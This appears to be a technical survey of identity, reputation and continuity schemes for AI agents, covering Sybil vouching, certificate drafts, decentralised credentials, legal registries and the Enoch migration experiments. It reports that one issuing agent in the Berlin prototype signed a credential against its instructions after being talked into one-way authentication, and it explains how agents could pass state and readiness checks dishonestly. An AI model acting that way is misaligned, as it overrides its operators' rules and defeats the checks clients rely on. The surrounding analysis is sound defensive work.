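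The limit held in tests with up to 10,000 false identities, as expected from the design. But the network has to start with a set of agents that everyone assumes to be honest. Admitting a payment also costs between 4 and 21 cents, while the average payment in the Anduin data was about 9 cents. The method therefore suits larger purchases better than the small payments that most agents make.

A client could also count vouches by owner, so a thousand agents with the same owner would share one vote. On Moltbook this would have reduced 1.5 million possible votes to about 17,000, but someone would still have had to check that the owners were different people. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that only trusted certification could eliminate the attack, and in practice the certifier has to check people by hand or in person. Credentials that prove personhood, like those proposed for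 Linux developers, also depend on such a check.

Unless agents are tied to accountable owners, their vouches may be worthless even when every credential is genuine. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists a swarm of individually valid agents among the threats to its own identity system. Another review, *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026), finds that the field still lacks a systematic way to tie an agent's code to a responsible user. Accountable owners would therefore give the strongest protection against false vouches, but they would also bring back an issuer.

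### Whether a new agent inherits its parent's vouches

A copy that shares the translator's key also shares the translator's vouches. Clients can choose a rule only if the new agent has its own key, whether it is a copy with the same memory or a specialist created for legal texts.

Suppose 12 independent agents have vouched for the translator, and Harbour then starts 1,000 new agents, each with its own key. Clients could treat them in several ways:

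| Rule | What the 1,000 new agents gain | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full inheritance | 12 vouches each | 12 genuine judgements become 12,000 |
| No inheritance | Nothing | Honest helpers can't find work |
| The translator vouches for them | One vouch each | Nothing limits how many it makes |
| They share the translator's limit | A part of a fixed total | One bad agent uses up the others' share |
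| The translator delegates a task | Authority for that task until a set date | The client still has to trust the translator |

Full inheritance would destroy the protection that graph defences offer. Under SybilLimit, the translator's 12 links would let through about 120 false agents, but 12,000 links would let through about 120,000. Mallory would need to earn a good reputation only once and could then copy it as often as she liked. Some vouches would also become false, because a client who praised the translator's legal work knows nothing about a new agent with different instructions. A vouch for the translator's code more plausibly covers an exact copy, but only until someone changes the code.

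Refusing all inheritance is safe for clients but creates a problem for honest operators, because a helper that exists for ten minutes will never collect vouches of its own. Harbour would be tempted to give every helper the translator's key instead, with all the drawbacks of a shared key.

If the translator vouches for its helpers, clients can see where each recommendation comes from. Under AIP's formula, a client that has vouched for the translator would give every helper a score of 0.64. But the helpers could vouch for helpers of their own. If each agent vouched for 20 new ones, four generations of helpers would score above 0.3, provided the server follows chains that long. That would be 168,420 agents (20 + 400 + 8,000 + 160,000), all relying on one client's vouch.

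A shared limit prevents this growth. If clients are willing to risk $1,000 on the translator, and its helpers can receive payments only through the translator's links, the helpers together can put at most $1,000 at risk, whether Harbour divides that amount among ten of them or a thousand. A vouch for good translation can't be limited this way because, unlike money, it can't be divided.

Delegation avoids the question of whether a helper inherits its parent's reputation. *Three Layers of Agent Trust*, by kai-agent-free, describes how a parent in AgentPass, another identity project, signs a statement that names a task and an expiry date. A helper can then prove that its parent, the translator, authorised it to review one contract until Friday. The helper gains no reputation it could use for other work, and the client decides whether the translator's record is good enough for the job.

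Whichever rule clients choose, an operator can exploit it if a helper's misconduct doesn't count against its parent. Mallory could keep one agent's record clean and let disposable helpers do the cheating. The Nexus Guard writes that an agent's misconduct damages the reputation of those who vouched for it, but AIP's list of scoring factors includes no such penalty. AgentValve has one, because a bad review destroys capacity on every link along the payment's route, including the links that lead to the parent.

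## Certificates and credentials issued to AI agents

Clients can hold an owner responsible for an agent only if someone certifies which agents belong to which owner. Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% of organisations give their agents separate identities, while 45.6% run agents on shared API keys, which work like passwords for programs. A service can't distinguish between agents that share a key, or block one without blocking the rest.

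Two kinds of design would give every agent its own key. In one, a CA issues certificates to agents much as it does to websites. In the other, agents have their own decentralised identifiers (DIDs) and collect credentials from issuers that their clients recognise.

### A certificate authority for agents

*Agent Public Key Infrastructure (APKI)* (Sharif, 2026) adapts web certificates to agents. It is an Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit to the IETF. The IETF lists it as an individual submission and has not adopted it, so it is not a standard. The latest version, 01, is dated 26 August 2026 and expires on 27 February 2027. It largely repeats the April version.

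An offline root CA certifies a CA for each organisation, and that CA certifies the organisation's agents. Harbour's translator would get a certificate in four steps:

1. The translator generates a key pair and asks Harbour's CA for a certificate under a name such as agent://harbour.example/translation/translator/t1. The last part of the name identifies one particular instance of the agent.
2. It sends evidence about its model, its software framework and its owner.
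3. The CA checks the evidence and calculates a trust score between 0 and 100.
4. The CA submits the certificate to at least one public log, modelled on Certificate Transparency, and adds the log's signed timestamp to the certificate.

Adding the timestamp in the last step changes the certificate, so its hash no longer matches the one the log signed. Web CAs avoid this problem by logging a precertificate first, but the draft's procedure does not include one.

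Certificates last one hour by default, and an agent renews halfway through, so one agent would add about 17,500 log entries a year. Harbour would have to spot an impostor's certificate among them. As with websites, a short lifetime stops someone who has stolen a key only if each new certificate uses a different key, which the renewal procedure does not require.

### Trust scores from the owner's own CA

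Each certificate in Sharif's design contains a score for the agent, so that clients can distinguish between degrees of trust instead of only checking whether the certificate is valid, as they would with an ordinary one. Up to 30 points come from the strength of the evidence, 20 from the organisation's reputation, 20 from the agent's history, and 15 each from what the CA knows about the model and the code. A new agent with no history can score at most 80, which is just enough for the highest of five tiers, the one that covers financial operations.

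Clients then report how the agent behaves. A successful job adds between half a point and two points, a policy violation costs 10 to 25, and a security incident resets the score to zero. Without good reports, the score falls steadily:

current score = max(0, last score − hourly rate × hours elapsed)

Sharif gives two points an hour as a typical rate and presents this decay as a gentle form of revocation. It would do little against a thief with a one-hour certificate, whose score would fall by only two points before the certificate expired. It would also penalize an honest agent with no work. If the translator finished its last job on Friday evening with a score of 80, its score would fall below 20 after 30 hours. Sharif recommends that the CA revoke a certificate at that point, so the translator could lose its certificate over a weekend.

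It is also unclear why an outsider should believe the score. Harbour runs the CA that issued the certificate and receives clients' reports. Sharif's safeguards include public logs, outside auditors and separate staff for scoring. He also lets clients adjust another organisation's scores, for instance by deducting ten points. But a client can choose a sensible deduction only if it already knows how carefully Harbour grades its own agents.

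Certificates can also list what an agent may do and how much it may spend. The draft recommends marking this list as non-critical, which in the web's certificate format means that software that doesn't recognise the list may ignore it. Sharif requires clients to refuse an agent whose permissions are missing or unreadable, but older software that doesn't implement this rule would accept the certificate and overlook the spending limit.

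### Why a stranger would still be refused

Each organisation publishes its CA certificates in a file called a trust bundle. A client must reject any agent whose organisation's bundle it has not already configured, and the client's and agent's organisations must first verify each other's identity and make an agreement. Sharif adds this rule because an impostor could otherwise register a domain that looks like Harbour's and run a CA there.

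The rule blocks the impostor, but it also blocks Harbour's translator the first time it offers work to a new publisher. APKI therefore suits companies that already do business together, whereas a web certificate from one recognised CA works even for visitors who have never heard of the website.

The draft also requires the root CA to withdraw a compromised organisation's CA within 60 seconds. This is hard to do while keeping the root's key offline, since someone would have to fetch and activate the key in that time.

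Other individual drafts also ask clients to trust an organisation that stands behind the agent:

- In Trujillo (2026), *Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance*, agents get their identities from templates signed by a CA, and clients can verify the chain of agents that spawned them. Organisations have to authorise dealings with each other's agents explicitly.
- Hood (2026), in *AGTP Agent Certificate Extension*, starts from a protocol in which agents simply state their own name, owner and permissions. The extension puts all three in a certificate, so that equipment on the network can check them before a request reaches its destination.
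- *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity*, another draft posted at the IETF, defines a single certificate field for the agent's owner, trust level, permissions and limits on delegation.

These drafts use the same basic certificate format but define different fields, so a client that understood one would not necessarily understand another.

### SPIFFE inside one organisation

Companies can already certify their own running programs, called workloads, with SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone). When a program asks for an identity, an authority inside the organisation checks properties of the process and issues a short-lived certificate or token. Otsuka and colleagues consider SPIFFE the most mature option for authenticating agents and the only one of the ten standards and guidelines they assessed that is ready for production.

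SPIFFE can distinguish thousands of simultaneous instances of the same agent, so Harbour's database could distinguish two copies of the translator if each runs as a separate workload and gets its own certificate. But SPIFFE certifies only that a trusted process is running. Otsuka and colleagues point out that it guarantees nothing about what the process will do next, and *Who is the 'I' in AI?* adds that it does not identify the model inside.

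A publisher outside Harbour has no reason to accept certificates from Harbour's SPIFFE authority unless the two companies have exchanged keys. Sharif's draft in effect extends this internal system to a company's partners. Its trust bundles are compatible with SPIFFE's, and an agent's certificate can contain names from both systems.

### The Berlin prototype

Researchers at the Technische Universität Berlin tried the other family of designs. Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, gave each agent a DID recorded on a shared ledger. An agent can replace its keys there without asking an issuer. The protocol works like this:

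1. An organisation's control software starts an agent and gives it a basic credential, which states little more than that it is an agent.
2. The agent shows this credential to an issuing agent in the same organisation, which proves its own identity in return. The issuing agent then signs a fuller credential with the first agent's role or permissions.
3. When agents from two organisations meet, each proves that it controls its DID and presents its fuller credential.
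4. Each looks up the other agent's keys and the issuer's keys on the ledger, and checks whether it trusts that issuer.

Outsiders can't check the basic credential because the control software's keys are not on the ledger, so the agent needs the fuller one.

The prototype had two organisations with two agents each, built on different software frameworks. The researchers let the language models run the whole procedure, with instructions in plain language. A model can't compute a signature reliably, so each agent had ordinary programs for signing and verifying, but the model decided when to use them and what to send.

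The team tested several OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Each model made 100 attempts to obtain a credential in each organisation and ten to authenticate an agent from the other organisation. GPT-4.1 nearly always succeeded at authenticating between organisations and at obtaining credentials in one of them, but it often failed to obtain them in the other, although the instructions were largely identical. Some agents forgot data they had already received, and others waited indefinitely after authenticating. Models also misspelled or dropped fields when passing credentials on, which invalidated the signatures.

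These failures wasted time but let nobody in. In a more serious case, an agent failed to authenticate itself, both agents agreed that one-way authentication was enough, and the issuing agent then signed the credential against its instructions. This happened once in at least 840 runs, but no attacker took part in any of them, so the experiment doesn't show how often a persuasive impostor would succeed.

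Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan to move the exchange of credentials into ordinary code, which another agent cannot persuade to skip a step. The model would still start conversations, decide which credentials to share and interpret unusual ones. Credentials may contain free text, such as a client's description of an agent's legal translations, so two organisations don't have to agree on a fixed format first.

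The design does not specify how an agent should decide which issuers to trust. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues suggest adapting the EU's system of official lists of trusted issuers, which would bring recognised authorities back into a scheme designed to avoid them.

### What AgentDID checks about an agent's state

A credential may be months old when an agent presents it, so *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also checks the agent's condition at that moment. Each agent has two key pairs. The administrative key can change the DID's public record, while the operational key signs everyday messages. If the owner keeps the administrative key elsewhere, someone who steals the operational key can't take over the DID.

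An issuer examines the agent before giving it credentials. It confirms who created the agent, tries out its tools, runs standard tests of its abilities and looks for a hidden statistical pattern in its text that indicates which model wrote it. When a client later meets the agent, it sends a random number, checks the signed reply and the credentials, and then makes two further checks:

- In the readiness probe, the agent has to complete a small task before a deadline. In the example, it summarises a text, looks up the date and computes a hash of the text. The client uses a language model to judge the reply, but checks the hash exactly.
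- In the context check, both sides compute a hash of their conversation so far. The agent signs its hash, and the client compares it with its own.

The context check can help show whether an agent has been reset. For example, a publisher might give the translator a job on Tuesday and later ask it for the hash.

| What happened to the translator | Result of the publisher's check |
|---|---|
| Harbour restored Monday's backup, and the conversation is gone | Fails |
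| Harbour restored Monday's backup but kept a transcript elsewhere | Can pass |
| Harbour copied the translator on Wednesday | Both copies pass |
| One copy then promised exclusivity to another publisher | Both copies still pass |

A matching hash shows that whoever controls the key has access to the right transcript, but not that the agent is using it or that only one agent has it. Xu and colleagues argue that an agent could pass with the wrong context only by forging a signature or finding two histories with the same hash. But the agent signs with its own key, so it can sign any hash without forging anything. A dishonest operator with the transcript can compute the correct hash for an agent that has forgotten the conversation.

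The readiness probe has a similar weakness, because an agent could pass the task to a more capable agent and sign the answer itself. The probe shows that the agent can get the task done in time, which may be all the client needs before placing an order, but not who did the work.

The client also has to trust the agent's owner and the issuer. Xu and colleagues assume that the owner set up the agent's identity correctly and that the issuer examined the agent honestly. Their security argument covers impostors and agents that misreport their condition, but not an issuer that certifies tools an agent has never had.

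Xu and colleagues tested AgentDID on Sepolia, a public test network for Ethereum. Registration took 15.4 seconds and would have cost about $0.88 at average prices on the main network, roughly ten times the average payment between agents in the Anduin data. A full check took about 13.5 seconds, and this barely changed as the number of simultaneous pairs of agents rose from one to 50. The test ran on one machine with far fewer agents than the millions the researchers have in mind, though they take the steady check time as a sign that the system can support large populations.

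### ERC-8004 and whether a ledger is a central registry

AgentDID uses a general-purpose Ethereum registry. ERC-8004, whose ratings Xiong and colleagues found so cheap to manipulate, defines registries specifically for agents. Each is a smart contract, which is a program that runs on the ledger:

- The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token and links it to a file that describes the agent and where to reach it.
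- The reputation registry records clients' ratings.
- The validation registry records requests for someone to check an agent's work, along with the results.

Anyone who pays the ledger's fee can register an agent, and nobody checks who they are. The registry shows which account controls the translator's token, but not who owns the account or how many processes have its key.

Such a ledger counts as a central registry if a single operator can refuse an entry. No single operator can do this on Ethereum, so a registry there is not central unless someone has the power to rewrite its program.

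The Berlin prototype did not meet the definition in practice. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues intend several organisations to govern the ledger together, but they tested the prototype on one run by the Province of British Columbia. Neither of the two simulated organisations helped run it, so the prototype's decentralised identifiers depended on a single operator.

### One translator and two helpers

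Suppose the translator may spend $100 and needs two helpers. One, Lex, will review a contract and is not allowed to spend anything. The other, Glossa, will buy access to a glossary for up to $20. Each helper generates its own key pair.

The Berlin team expects agents to create other agents and issue credentials to them, but did not test this, and AgentDID has no procedure for it. The right-hand column of the table therefore shows how the parts of these two designs would fit together.

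| | Sharif's draft | DIDs with credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | One each for the root CA, Harbour's CA, the translator, Lex and Glossa | One each for Harbour, the translator, Lex and Glossa, plus administrative keys under AgentDID |
| Translator's credential | Harbour's CA certifies its name, trust score and $100 limit | Harbour certifies that it may spend $100 and appoint helpers |
| Who signs for the helpers | Harbour's CA, at the translator's request | The translator |
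| Lex's credential | Name, score, permission to read the contract, hash of the translator's certificate | Lex's DID, permission to read the contract, expiry date, translator's DID |
| Glossa's credential | The same kinds of entry, with permission to buy the glossary and a $20 limit | The same kinds of entry, with permission to buy the glossary and a $20 limit |
| If Harbour revokes the translator | The CA also revokes both helpers | Clients have to notice and reject the helpers |

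Under Sharif's rules, a helper cannot have more authority, a higher spending limit or a better trust score than its parent. The CA checks this before it signs. Sharif also recommends at most five levels of delegation. But the rules limit each helper separately, so the translator could ask for ten helpers with a limit of $100 each, and together they could spend $1,000. Harbour would need a shared budget to prevent this.

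With DIDs, a client has to compare the credentials itself. When Glossa offers to pay $20, the seller checks the credential the translator issued to Glossa, then the one Harbour issued to the translator. The seller also needs a reason to trust Harbour, such as a vLEI. If the translator had mistakenly given Glossa a $500 limit, the translator's signature would still be valid, and only a seller that checked Harbour's credential would notice the mistake.

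Suppose someone steals the translator's key and Harbour revokes the translator's certificate. Harbour's CA records which agent spawned which, so it finds the translator's helpers, Lex and Glossa, and revokes their certificates too. Its online status service has to show the revocations within one second, and its published list within 60 seconds. Clients that check neither will accept the helpers until their certificates expire. A helper's certificate may outlast its parent's, because the draft does not require it to expire first.

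Automatic revocation also stops honest work. Lex might be halfway through the contract and have nothing to do with the theft. Harbour could start a replacement, but the client would have to wait, and Lex's unfinished work might be lost.

With DIDs, if Harbour withdraws only the translator's credential, Lex and Glossa can still prove control of their DIDs and show valid signatures from the translator. Only clients that check the whole chain back to Harbour will reject them.

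Harbour can also replace the translator's operational key on the ledger. In both prototypes, clients look up an issuer's current keys to verify its credentials, so everything the translator signed with the old key would fail verification, including the credentials of both helpers, Lex and Glossa. A client that had saved the old key would detect the change later, and Xu and colleagues save lookups to avoid repeated queries. The translator could then sign new credentials for the helpers, and both helpers would keep their DIDs and any reviews under them.

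Neither family detects a copy of Lex that uses the same key, because copying leaves no trace in a certificate, a credential or a ledger.

### The case for a public registry

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the law shouldn't try to identify individual agents this way. In its example, a household assistant starts 17 copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection. The copies consult agents from other companies, and three months later the FBI finds that the household has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can identify the one that approved the connection.

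It isn't clear how many agents this story contains. The copies began with the same model and instructions but did different jobs, while agents built on different models worked towards the same goal. An agent may also gradually change its model, instructions and memory until nothing of the original is left. Arbel and colleagues conclude that counting models or running processes will not give the law a stable party to hold responsible.

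One proposal is a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which AI agents would run but people would own. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. A public registry would record its owners and public keys. The agents in charge would hold its main private key and could issue limited permissions to other agents, so each copy of an agent might get a different one. Anything an agent did with these permissions would legally be the A-corp's act.

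This would help when an agent is copied. If two copies of the translator promised exclusivity to different publishers, the disappointed publisher could sue Harbour's A-corp without identifying the original. The registry would settle who has to pay, though it would not prevent the conflict. The publisher might recover only what the A-corp owned, because Arbel and colleagues' proposal would normally protect the owners' other assets.

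They also want the law to require registration, because although businesses can refuse to deal with unregistered agents, a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to check a certificate. Some clients would rather not know whom they are dealing with, and criminals may want anonymity on both sides. Both the agents' companies and the businesses that deal with the agents would therefore have duties, much as banks must identify their customers.

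Arbel and colleagues reject using a blockchain for the registry because blockchains are designed to work anonymously and without governments, whereas an A-corp exists to make owners answerable to the state. They would use ordinary databases and certificates, with a state or an authority it appoints as the trust anchor.

### Replies from decentralised designs

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* argues that a central issuer suits agents badly because people can fork, clone and retire them at machine speed on platforms that share no registrar. This is a good argument against registering every agent, but a weaker one against registering companies, since Harbour's entry would stay the same whether it ran one translator or a thousand. However, Arbel and colleagues also suggest recording individual agents' permissions in the registry, and those entries would need updating for every new agent.

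Decentralised designs can also give agents accountable owners. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* requires a link from each agent to a responsible person. With KERI and a vLEI, Harbour would control its own identifier and keys, and an outside body would certify only its legal name. A court could find Harbour, but the body that certified the name could not reassign Harbour's keys. An A-corp registry would record the keys as well, so a mistaken or malicious registrar could cut off an honest company or put an impostor's key under its name. But the registrar, like a CA, could help an owner who had lost every key.

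Several countries could run registries and recognise one another's entries, as they already do for companies, so that no single body would control every agent's identity. Arbel and colleagues accept that such coordination is slow and difficult. Even if it succeeded, a legal mandate would require agents to get some government's approval before doing business. Anyone who chose DIDs to avoid asking permission would probably reject that.

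According to Otsuka and colleagues, NIST's cybersecurity centre has published a concept paper on agent identity that names five areas of work but gives no guidance on how to build a system. A separate AI Agent Standards Initiative followed in February 2026. In April the United States still had no federal law on AI identity, so compulsory registration there would need new legislation.

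## Moving one agent between runtimes: the Enoch experiments

Certificates and registries can show who is responsible for an agent, but not whether it is still the same agent after its owner has changed its model or server. Zhao and Zhao studied this with Enoch, an open-source personal agent that they moved between computers, AI models and chat services. They wanted to know what has to carry over in a move, and how to make sure that only one instance continues afterwards.

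### What moves with the agent

Zhao and Zhao divide an agent into parts that persist and parts that its owner can replace. The parts that persist are the identity record, which contains the agent's name, ancestry and mission; its memory; and a known version of its code. The owner can replace the runtime and the chat channels. They claim that replacing a model need not end the agent's history, but not that all models are equally good or have the same personality.

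Whether the agent keeps its identity depends on what its owner does with these parts:

| Operation | What happens | Is it the same agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | The process stops and starts again in the same installation | Yes |
| Migration | The identity record, memory and code continue in a new runtime, and the old instance loses its authority | Yes |
| Replication | Another instance receives the same state | Only the instance with authority continues the agent |
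| Descent | A copy of the code starts with a new identity, mission and history | No |

Enoch itself came about by descent. An earlier paper, *Code Is the Body* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026), describes a line of four agents called Lucy, Adam, Seth and Enoch. A program now creates each new agent by copying the parent's code, writing a new identity record and running the inherited tests. The new agent doesn't receive the parent's memories or credentials. Strangers should not rely on an agent's recorded ancestry, because the lineage records are not tamper-evident.

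Zhao and Zhao treat the authority to continue as separate from the agent's files, so copying the files does not transfer it. They do not resolve how several active instances of one agent should share responsibility or merge their memories.

### A move in six phases

If Harbour moved its translator to a rented server in the middle of a job, the protocol would work like this:

1. **Stop and fence.** The translator finishes its current step and pauses the job. Exporting it marks the old installation as fenced, so its software refuses to start again.
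2. **Checkpoint.** The software saves the identity record, memory, code version and paused job as portable files, with their hashes.
3. **Validate.** The new server checks the files and rejects them if any are missing or damaged, or if the code version doesn't match.
4. **Bind.** Harbour connects the agent to its new model, orchestration software and chat channel.
5. **Restore.** The new runtime loads the identity record, memory and job.
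6. **Verify and resume.** Harbour checks the result and gives the new instance authority to act. The translator then continues the job from the saved step.

No instance has authority between fencing and resumption. If the move fails partway, Harbour temporarily has no translator, which is safer than having two.

*Beyond Memory* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a similar handover in which this gap is also deliberate. The two designs differ in how they recover from a failed move. In He and Yu's design, an owner who has fenced the old instance can only retry the new one or choose another target. Enoch lets an operator remove the fence from the old installation after deciding that no new instance is active. The software doesn't contact the new machine to check, so a mistaken operator could end up with two active translators.

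He and Yu also treat restoring a backup as a new step forward, which brings back old content but keeps the current permissions and authority. Monday's backup could therefore restore the translator's memory without reviving a credential that Harbour withdrew on Wednesday. They tested their rules by exploring every sequence of up to seven steps in a simplified model, and found no violations in 2.8 million states. They did not test the rules on a real database or a running agent.

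### Six conditions for continuity

Zhao and Zhao require a move to preserve six conditions, which they call invariants. They also list what their tests leave out.

| Condition | Main evidence | Not tested |
|---|---|---|
| The identity record and ancestry stay the same unless someone authorises a change | Identity records matched exactly after the round trips | An authorised change of identity |
| Memory and unfinished tasks carry over | Paused tasks resumed, and the software rejected damaged files | A crash while the software converts old files to a new format |
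| The code is in a known version | The software rejected mismatched versions | Moving an agent and updating its code together |
| Only one instance has authority to continue | Exported installations refused to run | A detached copy, or a crash during an action in the outside world |
| The software reports missing capabilities before the agent acts | An offline test refused a task because the runtime lacked a protected workspace | A live move to a less capable runtime |
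| The agent keeps its own name apart from the labels of its software | Agents recalled their identity after a move | Misleading labels in the new environment |

The fourth condition matters most to clients who rely on there being only one translator, and it depends on a number that increases with each move.

### Why a rising number stops an old instance

Programmers already used such numbers to stop two programs from overwriting the same file. In an example from *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016), a program receives permission to write, together with the number 33, and then freezes. Its permission expires, and a second program receives number 34 and writes to the file. When the first program resumes, it tries to write with number 33, but the storage service rejects the write because it has already accepted one with number 34.

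The first program can't solve this by checking its own permission just before it writes, because it might freeze between the check and the write. The network can also delay a message after the program sends it. Kleppmann mentions an incident at GitHub in which messages arrived about 90 seconds late. The service that receives the message therefore has to check the permission.

Suppose Harbour's old server freezes while the translator has authority number 8, and Harbour starts the translator on a new server with number 9. The new instance buys a glossary from a shop that records the highest number it has received. The old instance then resumes and tries to buy the same glossary with number 8, and the shop refuses. But if the old instance emails a client to accept a job, the email provider delivers the message because it doesn't check authority numbers.

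If the old instance had reached the shop first, the shop would have had no reason to refuse number 8. Harbour could prevent this by sending the shop the new number as part of the move.

Enoch uses the number mainly inside the agent's own installation. The software stores the current number in its private files and checks it before certain actions, which stops a leftover process on the same machine. When another machine imports the agent, it has to choose a number higher than both the one in the exported files and any it has stored itself:

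new number > max(exported number, local number)

If Harbour exported the translator with number 8 to a server that had previously run it with number 11, the next number would have to be at least 12. This rule lets the agent return to a former host without reusing an old number. But the two machines share no lock or counter, and Zhao and Zhao did not show that an outside service would refuse an old instance.

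### Changing the machine, the model and the chat service

The first experiment used an Enoch agent that was already in service, with its own memory and 22 past tasks. Zhao and Zhao moved it from a laptop to a desktop computer and back while it used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the chat service Slack. Then they replaced Codex with Anthropic's Claude Code, and finally Slack with Telegram. The identity record, memory, code version and all 22 task numbers survived. The authority number rose from 8 to 14, because both moves and restarts raise it.

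This is the most realistic of Zhao and Zhao's experiments but also the least controlled. The change from Codex to Claude Code replaced both the model and the orchestration software, so nobody can separate their effects. The agent had no unfinished task at the time. It opened a session on Telegram and delivered a startup message, but Zhao and Zhao did not test whether it could answer a user. They published only a summary of the records because the rest was private.

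The second experiment moved an unfinished task from a laptop to a desktop. On the laptop, a model put four records into a standard form. The software saved the result with its hash, paused the task and exported it in nine files. The desktop checked the saved result, continued the task and correctly calculated two category totals of 28 each and a grand total of 56. The old installation refused to restart. The agent's long-term memory was empty, and neither step used tools. The test therefore showed that a task can resume from a clean stopping point, but not that an agent can move in the middle of complicated work.

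### Five round trips and a planned interruption

For the third experiment, Zhao and Zhao fixed the procedure, inputs and code in advance and reported every case they started. Each case used a new agent with three numbers to add, a multiplier and two made-up phrases to remember. A round trip had three stages:

1. On the first machine, Codex recalled the agent's identity and the first phrase, then added the numbers. The software paused the task and exported the agent.
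2. A second AI service, Muse, answered questions about the agent's identity and memory, then multiplied the sum. The software stored the second phrase, completed the task and exported the agent again.
3. A new installation with Codex imported the agent and recalled both phrases and the final result.

In the five controls, agents did matching calculations in separate Codex sessions on one machine, without any export.

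| Group | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification run | 1 | Passed at the first attempt |
| Round trips | 5 | All passed at the first attempt |
| Controls without a move | 5 | All passed at the first attempt |
| Planned interruption | 1 | The first worker process died as planned, and the task finished after recovery |

All 14 exported installations, seven at each end, would not continue afterwards. Zhao and Zhao's results exclude an earlier pilot that an operator had to repair.

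Five successes are weak evidence of reliability. If moves succeeded independently and failed 45% of the time, five in a row would still succeed about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Zhao and Zhao don't estimate a failure rate. Each round trip also had to pass 28 checks on the agent's state and the records, but running more checks on the same move doesn't increase the number of moves tested.

An operator also had to pass requests to Muse in a live conversation. Several cases shared that conversation, so Muse may have retained material from earlier ones. The researchers also didn't know which model was behind Muse. The file checks are better evidence than Muse's answers because the checks don't depend on a model's description of itself.

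In the planned interruption, the researchers killed the process that was waiting for Muse's reply. Enoch's recovery function paused the task with its first result intact, and a new process sent a new request and completed the task once. The software rejected a reply that carried the old request's number. The first records lacked the recovery logs, which the team supplied later without repeating the run. The test didn't cover a process that dies just after placing an order, when the recovered agent might order again.

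### When the successor behaves differently

Zhao and Zhao claim only mechanical continuity, meaning that the right files, task and authority reached the new runtime. They note that an authorised successor may behave differently from its predecessor, and that an unauthorised copy may correctly answer every question about its identity.

An agent's performance can change considerably even if every byte of its memory survives. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had two small open models, Llama and Qwen, write memories of 48 invented histories and answer questions using each other's memories. The models wrote either free-form notes or records with fixed fields. The table gives the share of questions each model answered correctly.

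| Change of model | Old model, before | New model with the inherited memory | New model with memory it wrote itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen, notes | 37.6% | 33.9% | 47.2% |
| Qwen to Llama, notes | 47.2% | 47.5% | 37.6% |
| Llama to Qwen, fixed fields | 84.6% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Qwen to Llama, fixed fields | 98.8% | 84.5% | 84.6% |

Fixed fields made the memory portable, since it hardly mattered which model had written it. The agent's accuracy still changed by about 14 points when it moved to a new model, because the models differed in how well they used the same records. When the notes were free-form, Qwen did much worse with Llama's than with its own, mainly because Llama had left out more facts. Goyal and Ray advise owners to keep the original history where privacy rules allow. Qwen could rebuild good notes from that history in 34 of 48 cases, while rewriting the inherited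 notes alone never restored 90% of the performance a model had with its own notes.

Character can change as well. A separate study, *Identity Is More Than Recall* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026), gave three OpenAI models the same invented identity files. On eight of the profiles, the models scored about 56%, 57% and 80% for acting on the values and habits in the files. These scores are rough, because two AI judges differed by 12.5 points on average when they graded the same answers for the study's overall score.

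All 48 agents could name their parent when asked directly, but only one mentioned its parent when asked to describe itself. In these descriptions, 39 used the name of their software and only 14 used their own name. The Enoch round trips relied on direct questions, so they could not have revealed this problem. The study compared separate installations and did not test the same agent before and after a move.

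Similar behaviour is equally poor evidence that a move was authorised. In *The Cognitive Continuity Test*, He and Yu (2026) invented several hundred changes to agents' records, some legitimate and some not. A program that only compared the text of the old and new states accepted 60% of the invalid changes and rejected 21% of the valid ones. Their own checker, which also examined permissions and supporting evidence, classified every change correctly, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the test cases and the checker followed the same rules. The underlying argument doesn't depend on the test, because if an authorised and an unauthorised successor have identical states, examining those states can't tell them apart.

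### A copy that nobody approved

Enoch's protections depend on every instance running the proper software. Suppose someone copies the translator's directory, including its credentials, the day before Harbour moves it. The copy contains no fence, because Harbour has not exported the agent yet. Its authority number matches the number in its own files, so the internal check would presumably pass. The thief could also delete the check or write in a higher number.

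Zhao and Zhao didn't test a detached copy, and their guarantee doesn't extend to one. Harbour would have to stop it by other means:

- It could revoke the stolen credentials, but some clients might learn of this late or not at all.
- Services could check authority numbers themselves. The numbers would then need a signature from a key that the thief doesn't have, or the thief could simply claim a higher one.
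- An outside authority could keep the current number and confirm it to anyone who asks. Everyone would then depend on that authority being honest and available.

*Beyond Memory* (He and Yu) points out that a remote revocation service can guarantee only that its information is no older than some limit. To refuse a withdrawn instance without delay, a service has to check whether the instance has been withdrawn and carry out the action in a single step. A bank could do this for payments from its own accounts, but not for emails that the translator sends through another company.

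The design also depends on the custodian, the person who controls the agent's files and approves each move. Custodians must activate only one new instance, look after old backups and make sure that no successor is running before they remove a fence. They must also decide whether an agent may use new powers offered by its new runtime. A custodian can get any of these wrong by mistake, or can run two translators on purpose. If Harbour cheated by selling the same exclusive contract twice, it would still control Enoch's records.

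### What a signed migration record could tell a stranger

Harbour could publish a signed record of each move. Zhao and Zhao don't propose this as a way to convince strangers, so its value here is an inference from their design and from He and Yu's work. The record might contain:

- the translator's old and new public keys
- hashes of its identity record, memory and code
- the old and new models
- the new authority number and the date
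- signatures from the old key and from a Harbour key that the translator's server never holds

A publisher that had worked with the translator before could then see that Harbour had approved the new key and which parts of the agent had changed. If the new server generates its own key, an instance left on the old server has only the retired key. A thief with the old key could sign a conflicting record, as can happen in KERI, but could not add Harbour's signature. A publisher meeting Harbour for the first time would still need a reason to trust that signature, such as a certificate or an introducer.

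The signatures alone would not show that the move had gone through, because software might sign a record just before the final step fails. He and Yu therefore distinguish a valid signature from proof that the change is in the official history. The publisher should look for the record in a log that others can also inspect.

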